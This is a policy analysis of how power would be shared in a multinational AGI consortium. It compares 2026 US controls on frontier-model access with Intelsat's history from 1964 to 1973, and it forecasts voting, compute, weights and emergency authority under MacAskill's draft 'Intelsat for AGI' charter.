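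A broader claim followed on 17 July. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the early users themselves. One person said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, that companies take part voluntarily, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

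On 4 August officials presented a finished or nearly finished framework to the leading companies, which agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The White House chose not to publish the framework. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it leaves out open models and does not clearly define a national security risk, and that nobody could say whether foreign governments might be trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then, companies were competing for trusted-partner status without knowing how to qualify (The Information, *Confusion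 Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*).

The evidence is good for June, because OpenAI announced that it was acting on a government request. The evidence since then is thinner and comes largely from unnamed sources on one side and an unnamed official on the other. The two accounts may not conflict. No law requires approval, but *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the June order acts as a standing threat, which makes the framework "voluntary" in name only. It also accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and calls for Congress to write the rules.

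Foreigners still have some access. Axios reported in July that Anthropic still planned to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the EU had a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.5. But the Commerce Department could withdraw access again. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati foreign ministry official, asked for partners to be part of the process "rather than having something that gets imposed".

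This is close to what Stone describes at the IMF. The written rule leaves the decision to the companies, but officials influence it in conversations beforehand. A consortium's charter could promise all members equal access, and the American government could still arrange privately with the contractor which members get access first. Partners would have no broken rule to object to.

### The security case for withholding

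The leading state would be right to withhold some access to the weights. Every readable copy is another target, and nine governments would not guard their copies equally well. If each copy independently had a 3 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft among nine copies would be about 24 percent. A thief could remove the model's safeguards, and no member could get the weights back.

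But the same reasoning supports split keys. If each of nine key shares had the same 3 percent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that a thief would collect six that year would be about one in 18 million, assuming the thefts were independent. The true figure would be much higher, because a spy service that breaks into one ministry will try the same method on the next, but it should still be far below 24 percent. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to deny partners readable weights, but a poor reason to deny them key shares.

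Training methods are harder to protect because encryption cannot secure what an engineer remembers. A method that halves the computing a training run needs might take only a paragraph to explain, and a partner that learned it could pass it to a national laboratory. Washington could fairly ask partners to stop competing projects before it shared such methods. Forethought's plan includes that bargain, since members would have to give up large training runs outside the consortium.

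Before voting on deployment, every member needs to know the conclusions of safety tests, such as that a model can help design a pathogen. But a detailed account of how testers got the model to do this is dangerous to circulate. A partner's own experts could read the full report in a guarded room without taking a copy, much as allied officials already read one another's secrets. If a state refused even this, the others would have to vote without the information they need. The case for withholding the model's written specification is weakest, since it describes how the model should behave and is of little use to a thief.

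### The forecast for weights and results

The United States would hold the weights at its own sites, through a company subject to US law, and could copy them before a board could meet. In ordinary years, partners would use the running model through accounts, much as customers do now, and receive published research and summaries of safety tests. American agencies would see new versions first, and officials would describe the delay for everyone else as a security review. Partners might hold encrypted copies and key shares, but these would protect them less than they might think, because the working copies would be unencrypted or only lightly protected against the host.

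In a crisis the American government would take a working copy of the model, ignore the split keys and stop sending updates to allied sites. It would not need to delete anything its partners held. Partners that had insisted on encrypted copies and a site of their own could keep running their last version until it became obsolete. The others would still have a legal claim to the model, but they could not run it.

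Withholding methods and findings would do less visible damage than seizing a data centre, and partners might take years to notice, so the need to keep their trust would only weakly restrain the leading state. The 1946 Act also suggests that Congress could end sharing when the president wanted it to continue. Stone's theory describes ordinary years well but is too optimistic about what follows a crisis, because a government can restore its partners' access but not the months of learning they missed.

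The contract with the developer would provide early evidence. The forecast gains support if all readable copies of the weights are on American soil, if the developer may delay partners' updates for unspecified security reasons, or if members learn of a new model from the press. Partners can easily measure the gap between versions by recording the date on which each government first used a model. A gap that grows from days to months would also support the forecast.

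The best evidence that the forecast is too pessimistic would be a yearly drill, allowed by Washington, in which six founders combined their key shares without the United States, decrypted the current model and ran it at an allied site with their own engineers. The forecast would also look wrong if the developer sent an alarming test result to every member on the same day, or if American officials asked to decrypt a stored model, four partners refused, and no copy turned up in use afterwards.

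## Checking the method against Intelsat, 1964 to 1973

Governments have not founded an AGI consortium, so nobody can check the four forecasts against events. But an analyst can ask the five questions behind them about Intelsat, the older satellite consortium on which Forethought modelled its proposal. Intelsat is a suitable test because its first charter gave the United States a majority on ordinary business and required wider consent for major decisions. Knowing the outcome makes this check easier than a real forecast, so the predictions here use only the 1964 agreements and what governments knew when they signed them.

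### Founding and votes

In May 1961, six weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man in space, President Kennedy committed the United States to a global system of communications satellites. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build it with other countries. Comsat was a private company, owned half by telephone and telegraph carriers and half by the public, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and a system imposed by Washington would have undermined that. It also needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and to allow ground stations on their soil.

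Eleven countries signed interim founding agreements in August 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Each member's share of the costs and votes was based on its expected long-distance telephone traffic. Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists 19 prospective members, with 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, and less for the rest. Comsat held the American share and managed the system under the general direction of a committee of the larger shareholders.

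Comsat held 61 of the 100 votes. A simple majority settled ordinary matters, so Comsat could decide them alone. Fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and launches, needed 12.5 votes more than the largest member held, or 73.5 in all. The European members held 30.5 votes, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5. If all the Europeans refused, the other members could reach only 69.5 votes, so a united Europe could block a major decision.

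For some decisions on the first satellites, however, the requirement fell after 60 days to the largest vote plus 8.5, or 69.5. Washington had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe, and their votes, combined with the American votes, were just enough to override a European veto. The partners could not override an American veto, because they had only 39 votes among them.

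### The forecast an analyst could have made

| Channel | Intelsat's equivalent | Position in 1964 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Rockets and control of the satellites | Only the United States could launch them for the West; Comsat would operate them | Washington refuses launches it dislikes, without a vote |
| Staff | The management | Comsat employed the engineers | Partners depend on Comsat's account and cannot easily replace it |
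| Emergency authority | Satellite failures and political crises | Comsat could act before the committee met | Comsat repairs faults alone; in a crisis Washington takes capacity for itself |
| Weights and results | Contracts, patents and technical data | Comsat judged the bids and held the documents | American firms win most of the work; partners get data late or in part |

The question about trust would have softened these forecasts. An international telephone call needs a ground station at each end, so the network would have been worth little to the United States without its partners. An analyst would therefore have expected Washington to avoid cutting off members and to use its control quietly.

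### Rockets and would-be rivals

The United States used its control of rockets much as the method predicts. In September 1965 President Lyndon Johnson endorsed a policy on helping other countries develop communications satellites. The 1967 revision of the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338* (1965) allowed officials to refuse satellites, rockets, launches and manufacturing methods to any country that would use them in ways inconsistent with the single global system. Officials did not have to accept an applicant's word about its plans. They enforced the policy through ordinary export licences, and Intelsat's members had no vote on the policy or the licences.

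The policy's best-known target was Symphonie, a communications satellite that France and West Germany agreed to build in June 1967. Both countries already belonged to Intelsat. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970) concluded that they wanted a larger share of Intelsat's contracts and a stronger position against the United States in space technology. The two governments described Symphonie as an experiment, but French officials privately called it the first stage of a working system.

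In October 1968 NASA offered to launch Symphonie for a fee if both sides could agree that it was experimental. A French diplomat approved of the offer but regretted that the American definition of "experimental" seemed to exclude regular government traffic. The programme's directors took the offer as a refusal to launch an operational system and turned to a European rocket.

The American embassy's report of that conversation accompanies *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memorandum from the Office of Telecommunications Management that explains the reasons for the policy. It calls launches "the one area where the United States can protect its commitments" to Intelsat. It advises against promising a launch even to Canada, because France would immediately ask for the same. It also defends the policy on the respectable ground that large countries with their own satellites would neglect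 the needs of small ones.

Europe then sought a general promise of launches. In October 1970 U. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, told the European negotiators that the United States would launch their regional satellites unless Intelsat found against them, regardless of how the United States had voted. Comsat's president, Joseph Charyk, objected. Johnson (1971), in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*, assured Charyk that Washington would now promise a launch only if two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly approved the satellite. In a note sent with the letter, Johnson explained that he had used wording Comsat gave his office the day before.

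The new wording halved the number of votes opponents would need to stop a launch. Intelsat had 77 members, each with one vote in the planned assembly. If all of them voted, opponents would have needed 52 votes under the October promise but only 26 under the January version. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" that a proposal could win two-thirds if the United States opposed it.

Some American officials disliked the result. NASA's *Items of Interest* (1971) records that at a meeting that August, the president's science adviser and the head of his telecommunications office called a similar formula a "blatant U.S. veto" and wanted to sell Europe rockets as well. In September Washington offered to sell the rockets and promised to launch any system Intelsat had approved. It would usually also launch systems the United States had supported there, and it would decide the rest case by case.

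Europe's rocket failed in November 1971, and European governments cancelled it in 1973. France and West Germany had built and paid for two Symphonie satellites, which the Soviet Union could not launch before 1976, so they accepted American terms. According to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*, the satellites went up from Cape Canaveral in 1974 and 1975 on condition that their owners used them for experimental and humanitarian purposes, not commercial ones. Intelsat's new charter allowed regional systems by then, but the United States could still limit how two members used their own satellites because it controlled the rockets.

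### Comsat's staff

The forecast for staff was accurate while the interim agreements lasted. Comsat's engineers designed the system, ran it day to day and recommended the type of satellite. Comsat also signed the contracts on Intelsat's behalf, including leases for control stations in Italy and Australia (*Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference*, 1969). Partners had two safeguards. Any representative on the committee could demand the information they needed to do their job, and members could nominate technicians to help assess designs, although Comsat had to approve each nominee.

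These safeguards did not satisfy the partners, who complained that Comsat kept research for its own laboratories. Under their pressure, Comsat raised the share of research it contracted out from 13 percent in 1968 to 50 percent in 1972. A good analyst might have foreseen the complaint, but could not have predicted from the five questions that the United States would agree to hand over the management altogether, as it did in the permanent agreements.

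### Failures and a Pentagon plan

As Intelsat's manager, Comsat handled satellite failures. In the summer of 1969 the main Atlantic satellite failed shortly before the Moon landing, and Comsat brought Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, out of retirement to help carry the traffic. The partners had no reason to object, since they all wanted the service restored. The founding agreements also protected Comsat, because no member could claim damages from another if a satellite failed.

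The closest thing to a government takeover came in early 1964, before Intelsat existed, when the Pentagon was negotiating with Comsat to use about half of the planned system for American government communications. State Department papers in *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues* show that Sweden and Austria refused outright to join such a system. A British diplomat reported that the European governments collectively considered it a "political non-starter". The president's telecommunications adviser warned that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. The armed forces ended up with separate satellites.

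The episode supports asking about trust, because partners who had not yet signed could make the plan too costly. It does not show what Washington would have done in a crisis after they had joined, so that part of the forecast remains untested. The United States seems never to have seized Intelsat's capacity or cut off a member between 1964 and 1973, and it had less need to because it had its own military satellites.

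### Contracts, patents and data

American firms won most of the work. According to the CIA, companies outside the United States did none of the work on the first generation of satellites, 3 percent on the second, 6 percent on the third and between 28 and 37 percent on the fourth. In 1972 the United States supplied 52 percent of Intelsat's capital but received 92 percent of its spending, presumably because that spending also covered rockets and Comsat's own costs.

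This is weaker evidence of American favouritism than it looks. The agreements required Comsat to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts among members only when bids were equally good. American companies had a long lead, helped by research that NASA and the military had paid for. The later rise in the foreign share suggests that European firms were catching up, and perhaps that Comsat was responding to pressure. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

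Partners got more technical data than the method would have predicted. The agreements required contractors to disclose inventions and data from Intelsat work to the committee, and any member's companies could use them without paying royalties. The agreements also limited the American policy of withholding satellite technology, because the White House expressly exempted these disclosures when it revised the policy in 1967.

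The promise left out some of the help a rival system would have needed. Companies could use the data only for Intelsat's own satellites, so Symphonie's builders got no free licence. The promise also excluded rockets. For contracts it had signed before August 1964, including the one for Early Bird, Comsat had only to make its best efforts to obtain the same rights.

### Why the formal majority disappeared

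In 1973 the permanent agreements replaced the interim ones and greatly reduced American power on paper.

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Permanent agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61 percent, with a floor of about 50.6 | No more than 40 percent, whatever its use |
| Manager | Comsat | Intelsat's own staff, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Governing bodies | One committee, voting by share | An assembly with one vote per state, a meeting of shareholders and a board based on shares |
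| Owner of the satellites | The shareholders jointly | Intelsat |
| Separate regional systems | Ruled out | Possible after review by the assembly |

Growing membership explains part of the change. COMSAT (1978) reports that Intelsat grew from 11 countries to more than 100 in COMSAT's first 15 years. The founders had limited newcomers to a combined 17 percent of the shares, so the American share could fall only from 61 percent to about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83). By 1972 it was already near that floor. New members could therefore reduce the American majority, but only a new agreement could end it.

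The United States had promised a conference on the permanent organisation from the start. According to a State Department paper of February 1964, American bargaining power might be "at its peak" in the early years, while the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. The Europeans were expected to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the interim one. They got a commitment to hold the conference, which the United States opened in February 1969.

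But the promise had no penalty for delay. The interim agreements were to stay in force until others replaced them, so the United States kept its majority for as long as the talks continued. The target date was 1 January 1970, but the new agreements did not take effect until February 1973. Forethought finds that American negotiators had wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The three extra years of control were useful to the United States, though talks among so many countries would probably have been slow anyway.

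The rest of the change came from European bargaining. In 1964 the Europeans had insisted on negotiating as a bloc, although Comsat preferred to deal with each country separately. They had also considered building a rival system but found they lacked the technology. By 1969 they had Symphonie under way. According to the CIA memorandum, pressure from Symphonie's sponsors, other Europeans and Japan led the members to accept regional systems. In 1970 Japan and Australia, two of the states that Washington had brought in as a counterweight, proposed the compromise on which negotiators based the final text.

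American officials fought over the details and lost on some of them. The 1968 White House memorandum had recommended instructing Comsat to vote for an assembly of shareholders, because an assembly of governments might become too powerful. The final text, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), set up an assembly of governments and required a two-thirds vote for matters of substance. But it limited the assembly mostly to recommendations and views on general policy.

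The United States could accept these losses because Intelsat had achieved global coverage in 1969 with the type of satellite Washington preferred. It also wanted to keep other countries in Intelsat and out of Intersputnik, the smaller Soviet-led network that began in 1971, and by then this mattered more to it than being able to outvote them.

### What this does to the two theories

Ikenberry's theory explains the charter better than Stone's does. The United States was at the height of its advantage and offered to limit its own power later so that others would join. It then kept the promise, though nothing would have forced it to sign the new agreements. Its partners accepted a system built around American technology. The clause on data also held, and the Pentagon dropped a plan that its partners would not tolerate. An analyst who relied on Stone alone would probably have underestimated all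 of this.

Stone's theory fits the launch policy better. A few officials exchanged letters with Comsat's president and changed what the members could expect from the new charter while their governments were still negotiating it. But Stone describes occasional interventions in emergencies, after which the leading state hands control back. The launch restrictions lasted for years and were aimed more at the partners' alternatives to Intelsat than at Intelsat's own decisions.

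The earlier formula for a partner's tolerance shows why that worked. Washington refused to launch rival systems, which made its partners' outside options worse, so they would stay on terms they might otherwise have rejected. The five questions miss this because they cover only the charter's clauses. An analyst should also list what each partner would need to proceed without the others, starting with chips in the case of AI, and check which items the leading state controls.

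The policy also had a delayed drawback for the United States, because it gave Europe a reason to build its own rocket. European governments agreed to build Ariane in July 1973, and it first flew in December 1979. French ambitions and the wish for a European space industry also contributed to the decision. Europe took over 14 years from the first American restrictions to get an alternative, about as slow as the borrowers' retreat from the IMF.

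### Where the comparison breaks down

Satellites changed slowly enough for Intelsat's partners to learn. Intelsat used four generations in its first eight years, and European firms had time to win a larger share of the work on the fourth. Its new charter took effect four years after the charter talks opened, and an AGI project might produce its most important model in less time than that. In that case, a promise to share power later would be worth much less, unless it took effect automatically on a fixed date.

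Intelsat also had no secret core. It sold telephone and television links, its members received technical data, and the military kept its most sensitive traffic elsewhere. Comsat could hire foreigners or refuse them for ordinary business reasons. The case is therefore weak evidence about security clearances, and no evidence about a government that withholds a safety report or suspends foreign engineers during a scare.

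Leading in satellite communications also gave a country no lasting advantage. Owning the best satellite did not allow a country to disable everyone else's, and the satellite lost value as competitors appeared. Regional networks took some of Intelsat's traffic in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took more in the 1990s. In 1984 the United States itself allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat, which became a private company in 2001. A country can more easily give up a majority in an organisation like that than in one that might soon control the most powerful technology in the world.

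In the 1960s the United States could not complete an international call without foreign ground stations, whereas a data centre in Texas can run without any foreign government's consent. But American companies did not then depend on allied technology, as they now depend on Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. Partners in an AGI consortium would therefore have more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964 while negotiating the charter, but less once the machines were running.

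## A worked forecast for one draft charter

Of the four designs for a joint project, only "Intelsat for AGI" is detailed enough to forecast clause by clause. The philosopher Will MacAskill wrote the plan for Forethought and published it in January 2026 in two versions, a summary with his reasons and an appendix with a treaty in plain English. He expects many of the details to be wrong and offers them for criticism. The two versions differ on several points, and some of these differences would decide how much say the partners have.

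### The shares

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent combined. Another 10 percent would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that have neither trained very large models without permission nor attacked a member. Half of that 10 percent would be divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23 percent would be sold in stages to other countries and to companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that shares held by companies would carry no votes.

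MacAskill does not divide the 15 points among the eight partners. If the partners split the points by the size of their economies, Japan and Germany would get more than three each and New Zealand about 0.2. India could get about 0.9 points from the reserved shares without paying anything. Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on the board, so New Zealand would be a founder without a seat, and the Netherlands, the home of ASML, would be close to the cutoff.

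### The voting arithmetic

The United States would win every ordinary vote, because 52 points are a majority even if all 100 carry votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and the American share depends on who buys the 23 points and whether the reserved 10 points carry votes.

| Buyers of the 23 points | Reserved 10 points vote | Total votes | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies only, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5 percent |
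| Companies only, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6 percent |
| Countries buy half | Yes | 88.5 | 58.8 percent |
| Countries buy half | No | 78.5 | 66.2 percent |
| Countries buy all | Yes | 100 | 52 percent |
| Countries buy all | No | 90 | 57.8 percent |

The United States can pass major decisions alone until more than 78 points carry votes, because its 52 points are two-thirds of 78. If the reserved points carry votes, countries need to buy only a little over one point to end that power. Otherwise, they need to buy more than 11, almost half of the points on sale.

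The United States would therefore start with two-thirds of the votes and could try to keep them. The timing of share sales is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to offer the early stages to companies. Amending the treaty and excluding a willing country are both major decisions, but the United States could exclude a country alone while it still had two-thirds.

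MacAskill wants China to join after the founding, and his draft doesn't limit how much one country may buy. If China bought all 23 points, it would have more votes than the eight smaller founders combined, and the United States and China could pass major decisions without any of them.

The summary guards against both outcomes by also requiring two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision. The United States would then need five other founders to agree, whatever its share of the votes. But the treaty text in the appendix omits this requirement, probably by mistake, since MacAskill introduces the appendix as a more detailed version of the same proposal. Government lawyers would still go by the treaty text. Intelsat's founders avoided the problem by tying the threshold to the largest member's votes.

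### Clauses that could mean two things

It is uncertain whether the reserved points carry votes, but it seems more likely that they don't, which would favour the United States. The treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and promises non-members in good standing only profits, access to models and assurances. However, votes follow equity and countries may vote, which suggests that the reserved points do carry votes.

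The treaty text also puts half of the compute in the United States and the other half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so on a literal reading all of the compute could be in the United States, but the summary makes clear that MacAskill wants to spread the sites among the founders.

Kill switches and split weights appear only in the summary, which does not specify whether one leader could use the switches alone.

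The summary gives three examples of major decisions and the treaty lists nine, including the choice of company, limits on the AI's written specification, deployment and the release of weights. Both lists are open-ended, and neither document provides a way to decide whether a disputed matter counts as major. That question would probably go to an ordinary vote, which the United States would win.

MacAskill calls the treaty interim, with a permanent one due within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived, but the draft does not specify who appoints the committee or what happens if talks on the permanent treaty fail. Intelsat's interim agreements stayed in force until members replaced them.

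### Why the United States gets a majority

MacAskill's main reason is feasibility. The United States dominates AI, and he assumes that it would not join with less influence and that the most likely alternative is American control without partners. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* cites a precedent, the International Seabed Authority, which governments set up to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining. Without weighted voting, the Authority failed to get the United States to join. MacAskill's other reason is speed, since one member can settle ordinary business without long negotiations.

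MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, give another reason for fixing the votes in advance. If AGI made rapid population growth possible, perhaps by creating digital citizens, a country could gain votes under a one-person-one-vote rule by increasing its population.

The feasibility argument is sound but incomplete, because the IMF's example suggests that a leading state needs much less than 52 percent. Washington might give up a few points more readily than MacAskill assumes, because custody and American law would still give it control of the sites. By the same reasoning, partners would gain little from bargaining the American share down to 49 percent. The United States would need only one small ally to restore the majority, and the partners could instead use that bargaining power to get a data centre of their own.

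In the April interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) raised the most common objection to MacAskill's plan, which some people online had called dystopian because a US-led project that shuts down its competitors looks like preparation for a power grab. MacAskill conceded "a huge tension" and called this his main worry about such projects. He replied that he was looking for the best version of a multilateral project, and that if the world gets one, the alternative would probably have been a US project with no partners. He also expects that members writing the AI's specification together would forbid it to help any leader stage a coup, because each would fear that leader.

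MacAskill and Hadshar quantify this reply by supposing that each democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If *n* leaders would have to agree, the chance that all of them want to is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16 percent for four leaders.

The result depends on how many leaders would actually have to agree. If all six founders must agree, the chance is about 1 in 16,000. With the treaty text and company buyers, one leader is enough, and the chance is back to 20 percent. One leader is also enough under any voting rule if that leader's officials can seize the machines, so the plan's main benefit depends more on its physical safeguards than on its voting rules.

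The model also assumes that leaders go wrong independently. One commenter on the note recommended designs that can withstand several failures at once, especially failures with a common cause. Another doubted that elected governments had ever had the chance to seize so much power so quickly.

MacAskill himself has become more hesitant. Forethought explains in a footnote to the plan that this is because he now thinks it more likely that AI's improvement of its own software will have modest effects, and that commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI reliably do what people intend.

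### The forecast for each channel

The table applies the five questions to the draft. The percentages are rough judgements of the chance that the named party would get its way in a serious dispute. Two rows fall outside the four channels because the draft also gives the consortium power over its members' own AI projects and over the AI's specification.

| Channel or clause | Formal rule | Who would decide in practice | Confidence | Sign to watch |
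|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Half in the United States; kill switches in the summary only | Washington at American sites and through American operators abroad; hosts could stop their own sites | 90 percent | Who employs the engineers at the allied sites |
| Staff | None | American security officials | 85 percent | Partners' share of the people with access to the weights |
| Emergency authority | Deployment is a major decision; no rule on halts | Washington, by ordering the contractor to stop | 85 percent | A contract that puts national orders above the board's |
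| Weights and results | The consortium owns them; release is a major decision; split keys in the summary only | The contractor and the American government | 85 percent | Where the readable copies are |
| Training outside the project | Members need approval for runs above 10²⁷ operations | Washington, by ordinary vote | 70 percent | Approvals for American companies and refusals for others |
| The AI's specification | Two-thirds of votes; also six founders in the summary | Founders jointly for the text; the contractor for what the model learns | 55 percent | Whether partners may test the deployed model themselves |

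Under the clause on outside training, approving a large run is not on either list of major decisions, and the consortium may also move the threshold. An American majority could therefore let an American company train a large model outside the project and refuse a Japanese company the same permission. In the 1960s Washington used its launch policy to weaken its partners' alternatives to Intelsat, but here the partners would have agreed to the power in advance. Confidence is lower for this row because a refusal would be visible, a partner could build the model anyway, and punishing it would then be a major decision.

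The formal rule is most likely to hold for the specification clause, because nobody needs to change the specification within hours and every founder can read it. But partners who cannot test the finished model would have to trust the contractor to train it to follow the specification. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights could also retrain the model to follow different rules.

### A disputed halt, hour by hour

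In this invented scenario, all nine founders have approved the consortium's model, and an American contractor runs it at sites in Texas, the Netherlands and Japan. Each account records the user's government. The kill switches only trip a site's circuit breakers. It is 4 pm on a Friday in January in Washington, 10 pm in Amsterdam and 6 am on Saturday in Seoul.

At hour 0, American intelligence analysts tell the White House that a hostile state is using stolen accounts at a Korean power company to search for weaknesses in electricity grids. They believe the report but cannot share it without exposing a source.

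Two hours later, the commerce secretary orders the contractor to suspend every user outside the United States by 8 pm. The contractor's lawyers advise it to obey.

At hour 4, allied accounts stop working. Korean officials find out when they cannot log in. The contractor idles the Dutch and Japanese sites, while American agencies keep using the machines in Texas.

By hour 7, Japan and Korea have asked for evidence. The consortium's head of security, an American, refuses to share any and proposes a board meeting on Sunday, so that ministers in nine countries can prepare.

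At hour 14, around noon on Saturday in Amsterdam, European ministers discuss using the kill switch in Texas. No minister wants to act first. If the warning is true, they would be disabling a model that American defenders need, and the site's electricians could restore the power that day.

At hour 20, a newspaper reports that American agencies still have the model, and the allies stop arguing about the danger and start arguing about the exemption.

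The board meets by video at hour 44, which is noon on Sunday in Washington and 2 am on Monday in Seoul. Germany argues that running the model for one member alone is a new deployment, which requires two-thirds of the votes and six founders. The United States argues that it is a security measure and therefore ordinary business. The chair calls an ordinary vote on whether it is a new deployment or ordinary business, and the United States wins with its 52 points.

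By hour 72, Korea has traced and closed the stolen accounts. Washington offers to reconnect any ally that lets American officials monitor its accounts, and most accept within two weeks.

The outcome was settled between hours 2 and 4, when the contractor obeyed the order. The board did not meet until 40 hours later. A Korean engineer on a joint incident team could at least have learned that the accounts were Korean. Korea might then have closed them on the first evening, and Washington would have had little reason to cut off anyone else.

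Stone's theory predicts that control returns after a crisis, and here most of it does. The monitoring remains, however, and the allies accepted it because they had no other model as good. In a milder scenario, Washington might have feared a public quarrel and briefed its allies before the order. Ikenberry would expect this, but the June 2026 order suggests that partners should not rely on it.

### Three amendments

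The easiest change would be to write the founders' consent into the treaty and let any three founders require that a disputed matter be treated as major. The United States would then need five partners for all nine listed decisions, including amendments, no matter who bought the shares. A unanimity rule, such as the one at the international fusion project ITER, would go further, but it would let New Zealand alone block any decision.

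In the scenario, Germany and two allies could have had the exemption treated as a major decision at hour 44, and the exemption would have failed. The contractor would still have obeyed Washington. The amendment would have put the United States in open breach of the charter, but that would matter little to Washington unless it still needed its partners.

A second amendment would add the 72-hour limit on unequal treatment described earlier, with an act of Congress to bind the contractor. In the scenario, allied accounts stopped working at hour 4, so at hour 76 Washington would have had to switch off its own agencies or reconnect its allies, and would probably have reconnected them. With that law, the chance of an exemption lasting for weeks might fall from 85 percent to only about 50 percent, because a president could still claim a different legal power.

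The clause would work better if members had agreed on plans beforehand. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a special division to prepare responses to crises, including the theft of weights and "internal power grabs". Officials from several member states would have to write the plan for responding to a power grab, since one written by the leading state's own officials might not cover the likeliest case.

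The third amendment would give partners a data centre run by their own engineers, with an encrypted copy of the current model and enough key shares to decrypt it without the United States. In the scenario, the Dutch site could have reconnected allied users by hour 14 if six partners had agreed. The partners would have made that decision themselves, and might have decided against reconnecting in case the warning was true.

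Suppose a partner gets 10 a year from the consortium, would get 2 outside it and loses 20 from each override. By the earlier formula, it tolerates a yearly override chance of up to (10 − 2)/20, or 40 percent. If the partner-run site raises the value of leaving to 6 and, because users keep the older model, halves the loss to 10, the limit is (10 − 6)/10, again 40 percent. The partner is therefore no quicker to leave. But if overrides happen one year in five, its expected yearly benefit rises from 6 to 8.

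This amendment would help partners most but would be the hardest to get. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept kill switches. He mentions a milder variant, credited to Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and may destroy its own if others break the agreement. If ownership followed the founders' equity, the eight partners would own 15 of every 67 chips, or 22 percent, so destroying them would leave the United States with more than three-quarters of the original total. Partners should accept this variant only if their chips are on their own soil and their own engineers run them.

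None of the three amendments would prevent the United States from seizing the Texas site, but they would reduce what it gained by doing so and what its partners lost.

### Where discretion would sit in the other designs

| Channel | MAGIC | US-led allied partnership | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | The host state, and the states that supply the chips | The US government | The company, and the government where each site stands |
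| Staff | Whichever agencies run the background checks | American security agencies | The company, subject to the host government's vetting |
| Emergency authority | No rule; probably the director | The US government | The host government, under its own law |
| Weights and results | The staff who clear research for release | The US government, with partial access for allies | Management and the holders of high-vote shares |

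If MAGIC were built on a neutral site, the United States would not control the land or the police, but the project would still need American export licences for its chips. Without a voting rule, much would depend on the director and on which governments the director listened to, as it did in the IMF's handling of Mexico. Hausenloy and colleagues also want the project to vet research before sharing it even with scientists from member states, and to bar staff from similar AI work after they leave. The ban is a sensible defence against leaks, but it would also stop member states from doing what Britain did after 1946, when it rebuilt its atomic programme with the knowledge its scientists brought home from Los Alamos.

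There would be few surprises in the allied partnership, because the United States decides openly. Belfield expects that a joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. That is more notice than the Intelsat for AGI treaty text guarantees.

In Open Global Investment, the formal votes could be as misleading as in any treaty. Bostrom suggests several classes of shares, with one, ten or a thousand votes each, and stresses that the numbers are only illustrations. With those numbers, an investor who held 1 percent of the shares, all in the top class, would have 91 percent of the votes if everyone else held the lowest class. Foreign governments could therefore own most of the company but have almost no say in its decisions.

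He also allows for remote kill switches. Several countries would hold the keys, so a large enough group could stop the American data centres but no country could do so alone. An American president could accept this more easily than a switch for each founder. The group could use it to protect the company's foreign shareholders from seizure, but it would be too blunt a response to an ordinary export order, since it would also shut down the business those shareholders had invested in.
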